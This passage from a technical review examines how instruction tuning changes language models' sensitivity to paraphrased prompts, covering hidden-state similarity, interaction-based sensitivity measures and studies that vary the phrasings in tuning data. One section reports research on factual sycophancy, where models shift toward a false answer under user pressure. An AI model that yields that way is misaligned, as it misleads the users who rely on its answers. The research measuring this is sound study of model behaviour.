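The gains were generally largest where the fixed prompt gave the least varied answers. Part of this pattern is automatic, because a low starting value makes a large gain more likely. Llama's answers about the most important problem already varied so much that their entropy had little room to increase, since the entropy of 200 samples can't exceed 5.3 nats.

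These figures pool the answers to all ten paraphrases, so they mix within-prompt variability with differences between prompts. Entropy divides in much the same way as variance:

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid X) + I(X;Y),$$

where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average entropy within a paraphrase and $I(X;Y)$ is the part due to differences between paraphrases. With ten paraphrases, $I(X;Y)$ can be as high as $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, so it could account for all of Qwen2.5's increase of 1.66. But some of the paraphrases may simply have produced more varied answers than the original prompt. Llama's small fall suggests the opposite for that model: its average paraphrase gave less varied answers than the original.

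The scoring may also have exaggerated the effect of paraphrasing. Jang and colleagues ignored differences in capitals, punctuation and articles when comparing answers, but they would still have counted "climate change" and "global warming" as different.

Studies of longer responses suggest a smaller effect. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested 42 models on 30 open-ended queries, each written in five versions. It compared the responses using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The average similarity was 0.821 between responses to the same prompt and 0.781 between responses to different paraphrases. Embeddings may miss differences that matter to a reader, since two responses on the same topic can score as similar even if they make different points. *NoveltyBench* (2025) also reports that using a new paraphrase for each sample made responses only marginally more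 diverse.

By contrast, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that changing the phrasing clearly increased diversity. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 with the baseline phrasing to 3.99 with one that gave the model a poet persona. The poet prompt isn't equivalent to the baseline, however, because it asks for a different kind of response.

### Has anyone tested the link directly?

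A direct test would sample repeatedly from base and tuned models using the same set of equivalent prompts, then compare the variance within and between prompts. Jang and colleagues included no base models in their paraphrase experiment, so it can't show whether tuning increased the differences between prompts. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) separates these two sources of variance. Prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in originality and repeated sampling for 11%, but the prompts deliberately asked for different things.

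The closest test comes from De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*. They compared 23 base models with their tuned versions on questions with one true and one false option. For each question, they measured the log-odds of the true answer before and after adding pressure towards the false one, such as a user saying they were very sure the false answer was right.

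Without pressure, the log-odds of the true answer were higher in the tuned model than in the base model by a median of 10.75, and their standard deviation across questions was 3.9 times as large. Pressure moved the tuned models towards the false answer by a median of 2.67 more than it moved the base models. But the tuned models switched to the false answer less often, in 16.3% of cases compared with 23.3%, because they started much further from it. Relative to each model's own standard deviation, the effect of pressure did not differ reliably between tuned and base models.

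This resembles the illustration in which the model favours yes on both prompts. De Marez and colleagues kept only questions on which both models favoured the true answer without pressure, which excluded many of the cases where sharpening would be most likely to do harm. The benefit also depended on model size. Most of the tuned models that were easier to mislead than their base models had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

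A prompt that endorses a false answer isn't equivalent to a neutral one. Some of the control prompts were much closer to equivalent, adding only that the user was, for example, a child or a professor. These made the models switch answers less than 1% of the time, but De Marez and colleagues give this figure for all their models together, not separately for base and tuned models.

Liu and Chu suggest one way tuning could sharpen a model's outputs without making it more sensitive to paraphrases. They derive an approximate upper limit on how much the next token's log-probability can differ between two prompts. The limit depends on how steeply the log-probability changes with the model's hidden states (its internal representations of the prompt) and on how far apart the two prompts' hidden states are. Stretching the log-odds would make the log-probability change more steeply, but tuning could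 offset this by bringing the hidden states of equivalent prompts closer together.

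## What changes inside a model when instruction tuning makes it steadier?

Instruction-tuned models usually separate paraphrases from other sentences more sharply than their base models do, and small groups of words affect their answers more consistently across templates. These differences are modest and don't appear in every model, and nobody has shown that they cause the steadier answers. Most of the evidence comes from comparing already released models rather than from experiments that alter a model's internal workings.

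### Do paraphrases end up closer together?

Each layer of a language model computes a new hidden state (a long list of numbers) for every token in the prompt. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state in the final layer. If tuning taught a model to represent meaning instead of wording, this hidden state should become more alike for two paraphrases of a prompt.

Fierro and colleagues tested this with LLaMA-7B and its ten tuned versions. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity of paraphrases means little by itself, because some models give nearly all sentences similar hidden states. They therefore subtracted the average similarity of sentences that are not paraphrases:

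$$\text{gap} = \overline{\cos}(\text{paraphrases}) - \overline{\cos}(\text{non-paraphrases}).$$

The table shows the gap for the base model and five of the tuned versions. MRPC and TaPaCo are collections of paraphrased sentences, and ParaRel contains the factual sentences from the earlier consistency tests.

| Model | MRPC | TaPaCo | ParaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (base) | 0.010 | 0.140 | 0.474 |
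| Tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions | 0.045 | 0.308 | 0.629 |
| Tuned on Flan V2 | 0.035 | 0.250 | 0.603 |
| Tuned on Open Assistant | 0.023 | 0.174 | 0.553 |
| Tuned on GPT-4 Alpaca | 0.020 | 0.140 | 0.585 |
| Tuned on ShareGPT | 0.014 | 0.108 | 0.513 |

All ten tuned versions had a wider gap than LLaMA-7B on MRPC and ParaRel. On TaPaCo, eight had a wider gap, the GPT-4 Alpaca version tied, and the version tuned on ShareGPT (people's conversations with ChatGPT) had a narrower one.

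The size of the gap depends heavily on which non-paraphrases are used. In TaPaCo and ParaRel they are random sentences, so a model could tell them from paraphrases by the words alone. MRPC is a harder test because its non-paraphrases have similar wording but different meanings. On MRPC, the best tuned version had a gap of 0.045, which is more than four times that of LLaMA-7B but still very small. Even after tuning, sentences with similar wording had similar hidden states whether or not they meant the same thing.

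Models with wider gaps also weren't reliably more consistent. Across the ten tuned versions, the correlation between gap width and consistency on ParaRel is only about 0.1, calculated from the published scores. Falcon-7B-Instruct had a wider gap than Falcon-7B on all three datasets but was less consistent.

The prompts may explain some of the widening. On MRPC and TaPaCo, the tuned models' prompts included requests such as "What does this sentence mean?", which could lead a model to represent the meaning more clearly. One of LLaMA-7B's three prompts asked it to summarize the sentence, but the other two gave only the sentence or added the words "Consider the following sentence".

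Qin and colleagues later found that tuning did not consistently make a model's final hidden states more similar across equivalent prompts. They measured this similarity under different templates for 15 base models and their tuned versions. After tuning, it rose in seven pairs and fell in eight. For example, it rose from 0.898 to 0.987 in InternLM2-7B but fell from 0.911 to 0.795 in Llama-2-70B.

They conclude that overall similarity is too crude a measure of prompt sensitivity. Or tuning may not make equivalent prompts more similar inside most models. Their results don't contradict those of Fierro and colleagues, because they changed the prompts' layout instead of the wording and didn't subtract the similarity of unrelated prompts.

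### Three steps in recalling a fact

Fierro and colleagues also looked for the stage of processing at which tuning helps. They relied on an account of factual recall that Geva and colleagues published in 2023. Suppose a model has to complete "Marie Curie was born in". According to this account, it does so in three steps:

1. Over the early layers, the hidden state at the end of the name "Marie Curie" fills up with related information, such as physics, Poland and Warsaw.
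2. Information about the relation, "was born in", passes to the last token of the prompt.
3. Later attention layers, which move information between tokens, extract the attribute that fits the relation, in this case Warsaw.

A paraphrase such as "Marie Curie is originally from" rewords the relation but keeps the name, so one might expect tuning to help mainly with the second step.

To measure the first step, Fierro and colleagues projected the subject's hidden state onto the model's vocabulary, treating the intermediate state as if it were the final one to see which tokens it would make most likely. They counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages that mention the subject. All ten tuned versions had a higher share of such tokens than LLaMA-7B.

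This measure is fairly loose, since a word can appear near a name on Wikipedia without describing the person. The surrounding prompt may again be a confound, because a hidden state reflects the text before it and that text was different for the tuned models. Better recall of the subject also isn't enough by itself to improve consistency, since the Open Assistant version and one tuned on step-by-step reasoning both recalled more than LLaMA-7B but didn't give more consistent answers.

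For the second step, Fierro and colleagues first had to find the layers that represent the relation. They compared pairs of sentences with different subjects and different answers. Some pairs expressed the same relation in different words, and others expressed different relations. The two kinds of pair had similar hidden states in the first few layers, then diverged between layers 3 and 8. The researchers concluded that these layers carry much of the information about the relation.

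They then measured the gap between paraphrases and non-paraphrases in those layers. On average, the gap was about the same in LLaMA-7B as in the tuned versions, and with one of the three surrounding contexts it was larger in LLaMA-7B. So they found no evidence that tuning improves how a model represents the relation, which is the part a paraphrase changes.

For the third step, they measured the extraction rate, which is how often an attention layer's output, projected onto the vocabulary, had the model's eventual answer as its top token. The untuned LLaMA-7B had one of the highest rates, so tuning seems to have weakened this step in some versions. Among the ten tuned versions, those with higher extraction rates were more consistent. The correlations were statistically significant in seven layers between 13 and 21, where they ranged from 0.65 to 0.92.

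Fierro and colleagues infer from these results that tuning makes a model recall more about the subject, which makes its answers more consistent unless tuning also damages extraction. LLaMA-7B is less consistent than most of the tuned versions because it recalls less, while the least consistent tuned versions recall enough but extract it poorly.

This explanation is plausible, but it uses one step to explain the base model and another to explain the differences between tuned models, and there are only eleven models to fit. The Open Assistant version accounts for nearly half of the variance in consistency among the ten tuned versions, so it could strongly influence the correlations. A stronger test would be to improve recall or extraction in a single model and check whether its answers to paraphrases become more consistent.

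### Splitting an answer into the effects of word combinations

Qin and colleagues study how each combination of words in a question contributes to the model's answer, rather than examining hidden states. They also check whether that contribution stays the same when the template changes.

Their example is the phrase "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. Neither word suggests a beginner by itself, so the effect comes from the combination. To measure it, they mask words by replacing them with a special token and record the log-odds of the right answer each time. If $v(S)$ is the log-odds when only the words in $S$ are visible, the interaction between the two words is

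$$I_{\{\text{green, hand}\}} = v(\text{green, hand}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\varnothing).$$

Suppose the log-odds of the meaning "beginner" are −2.0 with both words masked, −1.8 with only "green" visible, −1.9 with only "hand" visible and 1.5 with both visible. Alone, "green" adds 0.2 and "hand" adds 0.1. The interaction is 1.5 + 1.8 + 1.9 − 2.0 = 3.2, which is nearly all of the total change of 3.5.

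For a larger set of words, the formula is

$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(S').$$

The interactions among the visible words, plus $v(\varnothing)$, always add up to the model's exact score. Qin and colleagues present this as a guarantee that the method is faithful to the model. But this is true of any function of the words, so it isn't evidence that the model computes its answers this way. They also found that the largest 3% to 5% of the interactions reproduced the models' scores with very little error, which is more informative.

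(The full method also includes interactions that take effect when at least one word in a set is visible. For example, either "terrible" or "awful" could be enough to make a review negative.)

The method requires a lot of computation. The question about which animal does not lay eggs has nine words and four options, so measuring all the interactions requires 8,192 masked versions of the question for each template.

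### The sensitivity measure

Qin and colleagues used five templates for each question, which differed only in details such as capital letters and colons. To compare two templates, $T$ and $\hat T$, they rescaled the interactions so that the largest had a size of 1, giving $\tilde I_S$. They kept the set $\Omega$ of interactions that were larger than 0.1 under at least one of the two templates. Their measure, Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS), is

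$$\text{IPS} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{T,\hat T}\left[\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{S \in \Omega} \frac{|\tilde I_S(T) - \tilde I_S(\hat T)|}{\big(|\tilde I_S(T)| + |\tilde I_S(\hat T)|\big)/2}\right].$$

IPS divides the change in each important interaction by the interaction's average size under the two templates, then averages the result over interactions, pairs of templates and questions $x$. IPS ranges from 0 to 2.

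In the question about eggs, for instance, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" moved the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" from 0.6242 to 0.6076, a ratio of only 0.03. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.5175 to −0.0594, so it stopped supporting the right answer, and its ratio is 2, the maximum. However, any change of sign gives a ratio of 2, so an interaction that moved from 0.11 to −0.01 would count just as much.

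Because of the rescaling, IPS doesn't change when tuning only sharpens a model's probabilities. If tuning multiplied all of the model's log-odds by six, every interaction would grow sixfold and IPS would stay the same, but POSIX could rise a lot. This may help explain an apparent conflict between studies. Chatterjee and colleagues found that Llama-2 chat models were more sensitive than their base models to paraphrases of open-ended requests. Qin and colleagues found the opposite in an additional experiment on open-ended requests, mainly with Llama-2 models. They could both be right if tuning made the pattern of interactions more stable but the probabilities more extreme.

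### Results for 50 models

Qin and colleagues calculated IPS for 50 open models. On ARC, the set of school science questions, it ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for the base model Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lowest score is high. If every important interaction kept its sign, each would have to change by a factor of about 4.5 to produce it. Models with lower IPS tended to give the same answer under different templates more often, so IPS tracks behaviour to some extent.

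The 50 models included 15 pairs of a base model and its instruct or chat version. On ARC, the tuned version had a lower IPS in 14 of them. The table shows six pairs.

| Models | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 1.578 | 1.368 | −0.210 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.655 | 1.473 | −0.182 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1.752 | 1.631 | −0.121 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.507 | 1.433 | −0.074 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.716 | 1.691 | −0.025 |
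| OLMoE-7B | 1.711 | 1.723 | +0.012 |

The direction of the change is very consistent, but the average drop across the 15 pairs was only about 0.09, or 5%. Model size made a bigger difference in the Llama-2 family, where going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters lowered the base model's IPS by 0.21. Qwen2-7B had the largest drop after tuning, but Qin and colleagues masked words with different tokens in its base and tuned versions, so some of the drop may come from that difference.

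In Qin and colleagues' examples where the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important interactions were still unstable, meaning that they changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. When the answer changed, about half of the interactions reversed sign and fewer than 7% were stable. It seems that a model can often reach the same answer even when the contributions that add up to it have shifted a great deal.

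### Why the gain is in small combinations

Tuning mostly stabilized interactions among a few words, which were already the most stable before tuning. Qin and colleagues divided the interactions into three groups by the number of words involved. In a 13-word question, the smallest group would contain interactions among up to four words, and the largest would contain those among nine or more. Tuning barely affected the interactions in the largest group, which were the least stable.

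Qin and colleagues infer that stable small combinations are easier for a model to learn. Their experiments don't test this directly, and part of the pattern may come from how interactions are calculated. An interaction between two words combines four scores, while one among ten words combines 1,024. If changing the template added independent random errors of equal size to the scores, the error in an interaction would double with every two extra words, making it 16 times as large for ten words as for two. That much noise could make any improvement in large combinations hard to detect.

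The same pattern appears with other factors too. Larger models and prompts with worked examples also had a lower IPS, with the greatest improvement in small combinations. So did dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, compared with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. Small combinations may become more stable whenever a model represents the task more clearly.

Most of these results come from multiple-choice questions with small layout changes. The experiment on open-ended requests tested larger changes, such as paraphrasing "bald or balding" as "losing their hair or bald". The overall results were the same, but for a much narrower set of models. All the comparisons are between released models, so they show that tuning is associated with lower IPS, but not whether more stable interactions make the answers steadier.

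### Do hidden states group prompts by wording or by meaning?

Prompts with the same meaning seem to share some features inside the model, but their wording also seems to have a large effect on those internal features. Researchers get different results depending on which features they measure.

Liu and Chu argue that the hidden states of equivalent prompts move further apart as a language model processes them. They measured the distance between these states in 11 small models, with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance grew from close to 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, the representations of pictures of the same kind of object tended to move closer together, at least until the final stage.

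The language model's distances aren't directly comparable with the image classifier's. Liu and Chu scaled each of the classifier's hidden states to a length of 1, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 shows that they didn't do this for the language model, whose hidden states may simply get longer from layer to layer. They also didn't measure how far apart prompts with different meanings were, so equivalent prompts could have moved apart in absolute terms and still been each other's nearest neighbours.

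Their comparison of different edits is better evidence that wording matters. In most cases, adding typos to a few words moved the hidden states further than replacing the same number of words with synonyms. A typo usually doesn't change the meaning, but it can split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens.

Liu and Chu also ran one of the few experiments that change a model's hidden states directly. While a model processed one prompt, they replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from an equivalent prompt. They then compared the probability of the right answer with its probability under the equivalent prompt. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC, the average difference in log-probability was 2.49 without the replacement, which is a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, and replacing it three quarters of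 the way through reduced it to 0.73, a factor of about 2.

This experiment shows that differences in hidden states contribute to differences in the output, as expected, since every later layer works from those states. It doesn't show why the hidden states differ or whether instruction tuning makes them differ less. A more practical version of the same idea is to train the model directly to make the hidden states of paraphrases more similar.

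*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) found more grouping by meaning. It sorted maths problems into clusters according to a model's internal activity. In seven of eight tuned models, between 70% and 84% of paraphrased problems stayed in their original cluster. Asking for a different solution method moved between 60% and 96% of problems to another cluster. In the eighth model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, only 48% of paraphrased problems stayed in their original cluster, so the influence of wording varies a lot even among tuned models.

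*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) looks at how a question changes a model's hidden states for the same text. The researchers worked out the change that a paraphrase of "What emotion does this text express?" produced in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tested how well that change predicted the hidden states under the original wording. The change was largely the same across wordings in most layers. This suggests the model represents the task similarly however the question is phrased, although the test covered only three paraphrases.

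### When the signal for the task is too weak

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that some equivalent prompts can fail because they produce the same representation of the task as the others, but a weaker one. They studied simple tasks such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. Some prompts described the task in an instruction, and others only gave examples.

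Researchers projected the output of each attention head, a unit within an attention layer, onto the vocabulary. Some heads produced words that describe the task. Given a prompt for the opposite of "push", for example, certain heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct favoured words such as "opposite" and "reverse" rather than the answer. On average, 73% of a task's heads of this kind were the same whether it was presented through instructions or examples.

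These heads were more active on prompts that led to correct answers. To test whether this activity affected the answers, Yang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs on failed prompts with their average outputs from successful prompts. Scaling up these outputs corrected some of the failures, and other heads, which retrieve the answer, then favoured the right answer more strongly.

Failures can also happen when a prompt activates the wrong task. In one test, the model had to name the maker of a product, but one example in the prompt paired Hwasong-6, a missile, with North Korea. North Korea could be read as either the maker or the country of origin. With this example included, the heads for naming the maker were less active and those for naming the country were more active.

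This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between released models, but the heads are only part of the explanation. Activating them recovered about 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. The method also works only for tasks that a few words can describe, and the researchers chose those words themselves.

The finding suggests that instruction tuning might make models steadier by making these heads respond strongly to a wider range of wordings. Yang and colleagues studied why one prompt works better than another, not why a tuned model differs from its base model. But the models they studied include both base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers could measure the heads' activity in each pair on the same paraphrases, then raise it in the base model to the tuned model's level and see whether the base model's answers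 become as consistent as the tuned model's.

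## How much depends on the phrasings in the tuning data?

Instruction-tuned models usually score a few points higher with instructions from their tuning data than with new ones, and their scores vary less. Tuning on several phrasings of each task seems to reduce variation on new tasks too, but only modestly, and it increased variation in one recent model. Adding more tasks raises average accuracy without reliably reducing the variation.

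### Familiar and unfamiliar instructions

If instruction tuning mostly teaches a model particular phrasings, its accuracy should fall when people word requests in their own way. To test this, Sun and colleagues asked 36 graduate students in natural language processing to write the instructions they would give a tuned model, and collected 319 instructions for more than 80 tasks. They compared these with instructions from each model's tuning data. For multiple-choice questions, for example, they used 50 instructions from the Flan collection, a larger successor to the original FLAN data.

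They tested the models on MMLU and on 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, which, like BBH, is a subset of BIG-bench. The prompts contained no worked examples, and they scored answers by forced choice. The table shows average accuracy in percent, plus or minus the standard deviation across instructions.

| Model | Seen instructions | Unseen instructions | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 57.3 ± 1.7 | 54.2 ± 5.1 | 3.1 |
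| Flan-T5-11B | 61.4 ± 2.1 | 59.2 ± 5.2 | 2.2 |
| Alpaca-7B | 44.1 ± 2.3 | 38.5 ± 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Alpaca-13B | 49.1 ± 2.6 | 43.9 ± 4.9 | 5.2 |
| T0++ (11B) | 52.6 ± 2.3 | 49.8 ± 2.8 | 2.8 |

Each figure is an average over four groups of tasks: MMLU, and the question-answering, yes-or-no and multi-class classification tasks from BIG-bench Lite. For Alpaca-13B, the standard deviations in the table are averages of the four groups' standard deviations. The paper gives 14.0 for the unseen instructions, which looks like a misprint because it is larger than the figure for any of the groups.

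The paper's text also overstates the drop in accuracy. It reports a drop of 6.9 points for Flan-T5-11B and an average drop of more than five points across the models, but the paper's results show drops of 2.2 and 3.8 points. Both the 2023 preprint by Sun and colleagues and the later conference version contain this mismatch. The drop was statistically significant for every model except T0++.

The increase in variation is more striking than the drop in accuracy. The standard deviation roughly doubled for the Alpaca models and more than doubled for the Flan-T5 models. Most of the increase came from certain groups of tasks. For Flan-T5-11B, the standard deviation rose from 1.8 to 8.5 points on the question-answering tasks from BIG-bench Lite, but only from 0.2 to 0.8 on MMLU, and it hardly changed on yes-or-no tasks.

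The loss of accuracy was uneven too. Alpaca-7B's accuracy fell from 32.1% to 16.4% on multi-class classification, but fell by an average of only 2.3 points in the other three groups. T0++ lost 11.4 points on yes-or-no tasks and almost nothing elsewhere. This pattern would arise if new wordings caused serious trouble on only a few tasks, whereas a general dependence on familiar wording should lower accuracy in all the groups.

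The two sets of instructions differ in specificity as well as familiarity. The seen ones are general instructions for a type of task, and the team used the same ones for every task of that type. The students wrote theirs for specific tasks in BIG-bench Lite. If the seen instructions are more like one another, they would produce less variation even in a model that had never trained on them. A cleaner experiment would tune two copies of a model on different sets of instructions and test both copies on both sets.

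Sun and colleagues also looked for ways to close the gap. Using a larger model didn't help, since the gap was no smaller in Flan-T5-11B than in versions with as few as 80 million parameters. Using a better base model didn't clearly help either. When they tuned Llama-7B and Llama-2-7B on the Alpaca data, the gap was narrower with Llama-2 in three task categories but wider in three others.

Worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap between seen and unseen instructions. On MMLU, Alpaca-7B scored 2.2 points lower with unseen instructions when the prompt had no examples, and 1.4 points lower when it had three. But the scores then depended more on which examples the prompt contained.

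### Wrong but familiar instructions

Sun and colleagues also gave Flan-T5-11B wrong instructions that it had seen during tuning. For each of seven BIG-bench tasks, they picked an instruction from the tuning data that belonged to a very different task with the same kind of output. For example, when the real task was to identify the language of a sentence, the wrong instruction was to name the category that four words belonged to.

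| Instruction | In the tuning data? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From the most similar task | Yes | 60.5% |
| From a different task | Yes | 57.4% |
| Correct, by the students | No | 56.8% |
| Correct, by the task's designer | No | 56.4% |
| Irrelevant nonsense | No | 39.3% |
| From the most similar task, with "not" added | Altered | 30.0% |

The wrong but familiar instructions did slightly better than the correct but unfamiliar ones. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may rely too much on having seen an instruction before. However, the difference is only 0.6 points, and the wrong instructions did better on just four of the seven tasks, so it would be safer to say that the two did about equally well.

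Even a tie is surprising, but it could arise because the input and the allowed answers often make the task obvious. A model that sees a sentence in Portuguese and has to choose from a list of languages can probably ignore an odd request to categorise four words. The instruction may then matter mainly for indicating the kind of output expected, which the wrong instructions still did correctly.

The model does seem to respond to what a familiar instruction means, at least sometimes. Adding "not" to the instruction cut its accuracy from 78.0% to 11.2% on a task about combinations of concepts, as one would expect if the model followed the instruction and avoided the right answer. On language identification, though, accuracy fell only from 38.9% to 36.9%.

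Sun and colleagues also asked whether an instruction does worse the further it is from anything in the tuning data. For each unseen instruction, they took the model's hidden state in the second-to-last layer as it produced its first token, and measured the distance to the nearest hidden state produced with a seen instruction. In Flan-T5-11B, the order of the four groups fits the idea quite well:

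| Tasks | Average distance | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 19.8 | 0.5 |
| BIG-bench Lite, yes-or-no | 25.3 | 2.0 |
| BIG-bench Lite, multi-class | 26.1 | 2.8 |
| BIG-bench Lite, question answering | 37.9 | 3.4 |

Four groups are too few to establish much, especially when the tasks differ. In a more detailed comparison, greater distance still went with a larger drop, but the link was weak (p = 0.08). MMLU might show so little sensitivity to new instructions because the students wrote general instructions for multiple-choice questions, which probably resembled those in the tuning data. This is another reason to be careful about generalising from MMLU.

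### More tasks or more phrasings?

If familiarity is what makes a model steady, tuning on more phrasings should help by leaving fewer wordings that are unlike anything in the data. To test this, researchers have to vary the number of phrasings while keeping the tasks fixed. They also have to control the amount of training. Sadrieh describes the tuning data in terms of $n$ datasets, where dataset $i$ has $m_i$ items and the researcher chooses a set of templates $S_i$ for it. If every chosen template is applied to every item, the number of training examples is

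$$N = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,|S_i|.$$

Doubling the number of templates therefore doubles the number of examples. Without a control for this, a benefit from extra training could look like a benefit from varied phrasing.

Sanh and colleagues avoided this problem by training every version of T0 for the same number of steps. They first kept the 39 training datasets fixed and changed the number of prompts per dataset. They then used all the available prompts for each dataset and increased the number of datasets. They measured variation with the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of accuracy across test prompts. This range ignores the best and worst prompts, so a single failure affects it less than it affects the spread.

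| Change in the tuning data | Median accuracy rose on | Interquartile range fell on |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 prompt per dataset to 5.7 on average | 8 of 11 test datasets | 7 of 11 |
| From 5.7 prompts to 8.03, adding altered tasks | 9 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| From 39 datasets to 49 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| From 49 datasets to 55 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

More prompts per dataset seem to reduce variation, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's claim of a consistent decrease. If extra prompts had no effect, the range would still narrow by chance on at least 7 of 11 datasets about 27% of the time, and on at least 8 about 11% of the time. Three of the 11 datasets are also rounds of the same entailment test, ANLI, so they aren't fully independent.

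In this experiment, tuning a model on one prompt per dataset raised its accuracy substantially over the base model but didn't consistently reduce how much its outputs varied across equivalent prompts.

The second row of the table is surprising because the added prompts are the ones that change the task. They may help because the model has to use the prompt to identify the task.

Adding datasets clearly raised accuracy but often widened the variation across prompts. Sanh and colleagues note that on some tests, including ANLI, certain prompts always did badly, so the gap grew as the others improved. In that case a user would still prefer the model trained on more datasets, since no prompt got worse.

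Wei and colleagues ran a similar experiment with FLAN and found almost no benefit from extra phrasings. They tuned models on seven types of task, using one or four datasets of each type and one, four or ten phrasings (templates) per dataset. Going from one dataset to four improved average performance on new types of task by almost 10%. Adding templates had a very small effect with one dataset and none with four. They call this result striking because they had written the extra templates to prevent overfitting.

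The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Wei and colleagues reported only average performance. Extra templates could have made FLAN's performance vary less between phrasings without changing its average. Their results still differ on accuracy. Sanh and colleagues suggest that their prompts helped because they were more varied in length and style. If so, ten similar templates may help little more than one. But FLAN was also a much larger model with a different architecture, and nobody has tested these explanations by tuning the same model on both sets of prompts.

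Adding a small number of paraphrases also did little in an experiment by Sun and colleagues. They ran it as a comparison for their own method, which trains a short prefix to make a model treat paraphrases alike. They had GPT-4 paraphrase about a thousand instructions from each collection and retrained the models with the paraphrases included. The gap between seen and unseen instructions on MMLU fell from 0.6 to 0.5 points in Flan-T5-3B and from 2.2 to 2.1 in Alpaca-7B. The paraphrases covered only about 2% of the 52,002 instructions in the Alpaca data.

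### The same question with newer models

In the best recent test, *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tuned each of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on the same 48 datasets, using either one template per dataset or all the suitable ones, usually 4 to 12. They then tested the models on 11 datasets from task types not in the tuning data. They scored outputs with Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the words match the expected answer. For each dataset, they found the average, best and worst scores across templates.

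The first number in each table cell is for tuning on one template per dataset, and the second is for tuning on several, shuffled together.

| Base model | Average | Worst template | Best template | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.514 → 0.554 | 0.308 → 0.406 | 0.618 → 0.632 | 0.310 → 0.226 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.634 → 0.668 | 0.416 → 0.485 | 0.753 → 0.770 | 0.337 → 0.285 |
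| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.479 → 0.531 | 0.210 → 0.310 | 0.629 → 0.623 | 0.419 → 0.313 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.639 → 0.642 | 0.519 → 0.458 | 0.730 → 0.721 | 0.211 → 0.263 |

In three of the four models, using several templates narrowed the gap by 15% to 27%, mostly by raising the worst score. The improvement is useful, but even the smallest remaining gap among the three is more than a third of that model's average score.

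Some of the improvement came from extra training, since a model that sees every item under several templates trains for more steps. Sadrieh and Štefánik checked this in the two small models by training on a single template for five epochs (passes through the data) instead of one. The extra epochs narrowed the gap from 0.419 to 0.365 in Llama-3.2-1B, about half the improvement from using several templates. In Qwen3-0.6B, they produced about a quarter of that improvement. Sadrieh and Štefánik didn't run this check on the larger models, so it's unclear how much of Qwen3-8B's improvement came from the variety of templates.

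Llama-3.1-8B is the exception. Its average score barely changed, but its worst score fell from 0.519 to 0.458. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that it had less room to improve because it already did well with one template, and that it did most of its learning in the first thousand steps. This could explain why it didn't benefit, but not really why its worst score fell. Rouge-L may be partly responsible, because it penalises a correct answer in the wrong format.

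Among the base models, only Qwen3-8B offers a useful comparison with the tuned versions. The other three mostly failed to give answers in the right form and averaged below 0.1, which kept their gaps small but doesn't show that they were consistent across phrasings. For Qwen3-8B, the gap was 0.449 before tuning, 0.337 after tuning on one template per dataset and 0.285 after tuning on several. Most of that drop came from instruction tuning itself, and the rest came from the extra phrasings.

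Developers have begun to add varied phrasings on purpose. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes how NVIDIA did this for its Nemotron models after the accuracy of early versions varied by up to 15 points when the same questions were phrased differently. The team combined hand-written opening instructions with answer formats, then had a model generate versions that differed in features such as tone, strictness, length and order. Other models filtered out faulty versions. For Nemotron 3 Nano, 25% of the prompts in this part of the training data were standard and 75% were varied. Variation across prompts fell by about half on tests of science, general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

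This result is encouraging because it comes from the full training of a recent model, including reinforcement learning. But it isn't a controlled comparison, so other changes between the early and final versions may have contributed.

In a smaller experiment, *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) kept the task fixed and varied only the number of training formats. Training with ten formats instead of five improved performance on five held-out formats for two of the three rounds of ANLI and slightly reduced it for the third. Scores generally varied less across the held-out formats as the number of training formats grew. These results may not carry over to ordinary tuning, because the training objective rewarded the model for giving the same answer under different formats.

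### Deliberately flawed instructions

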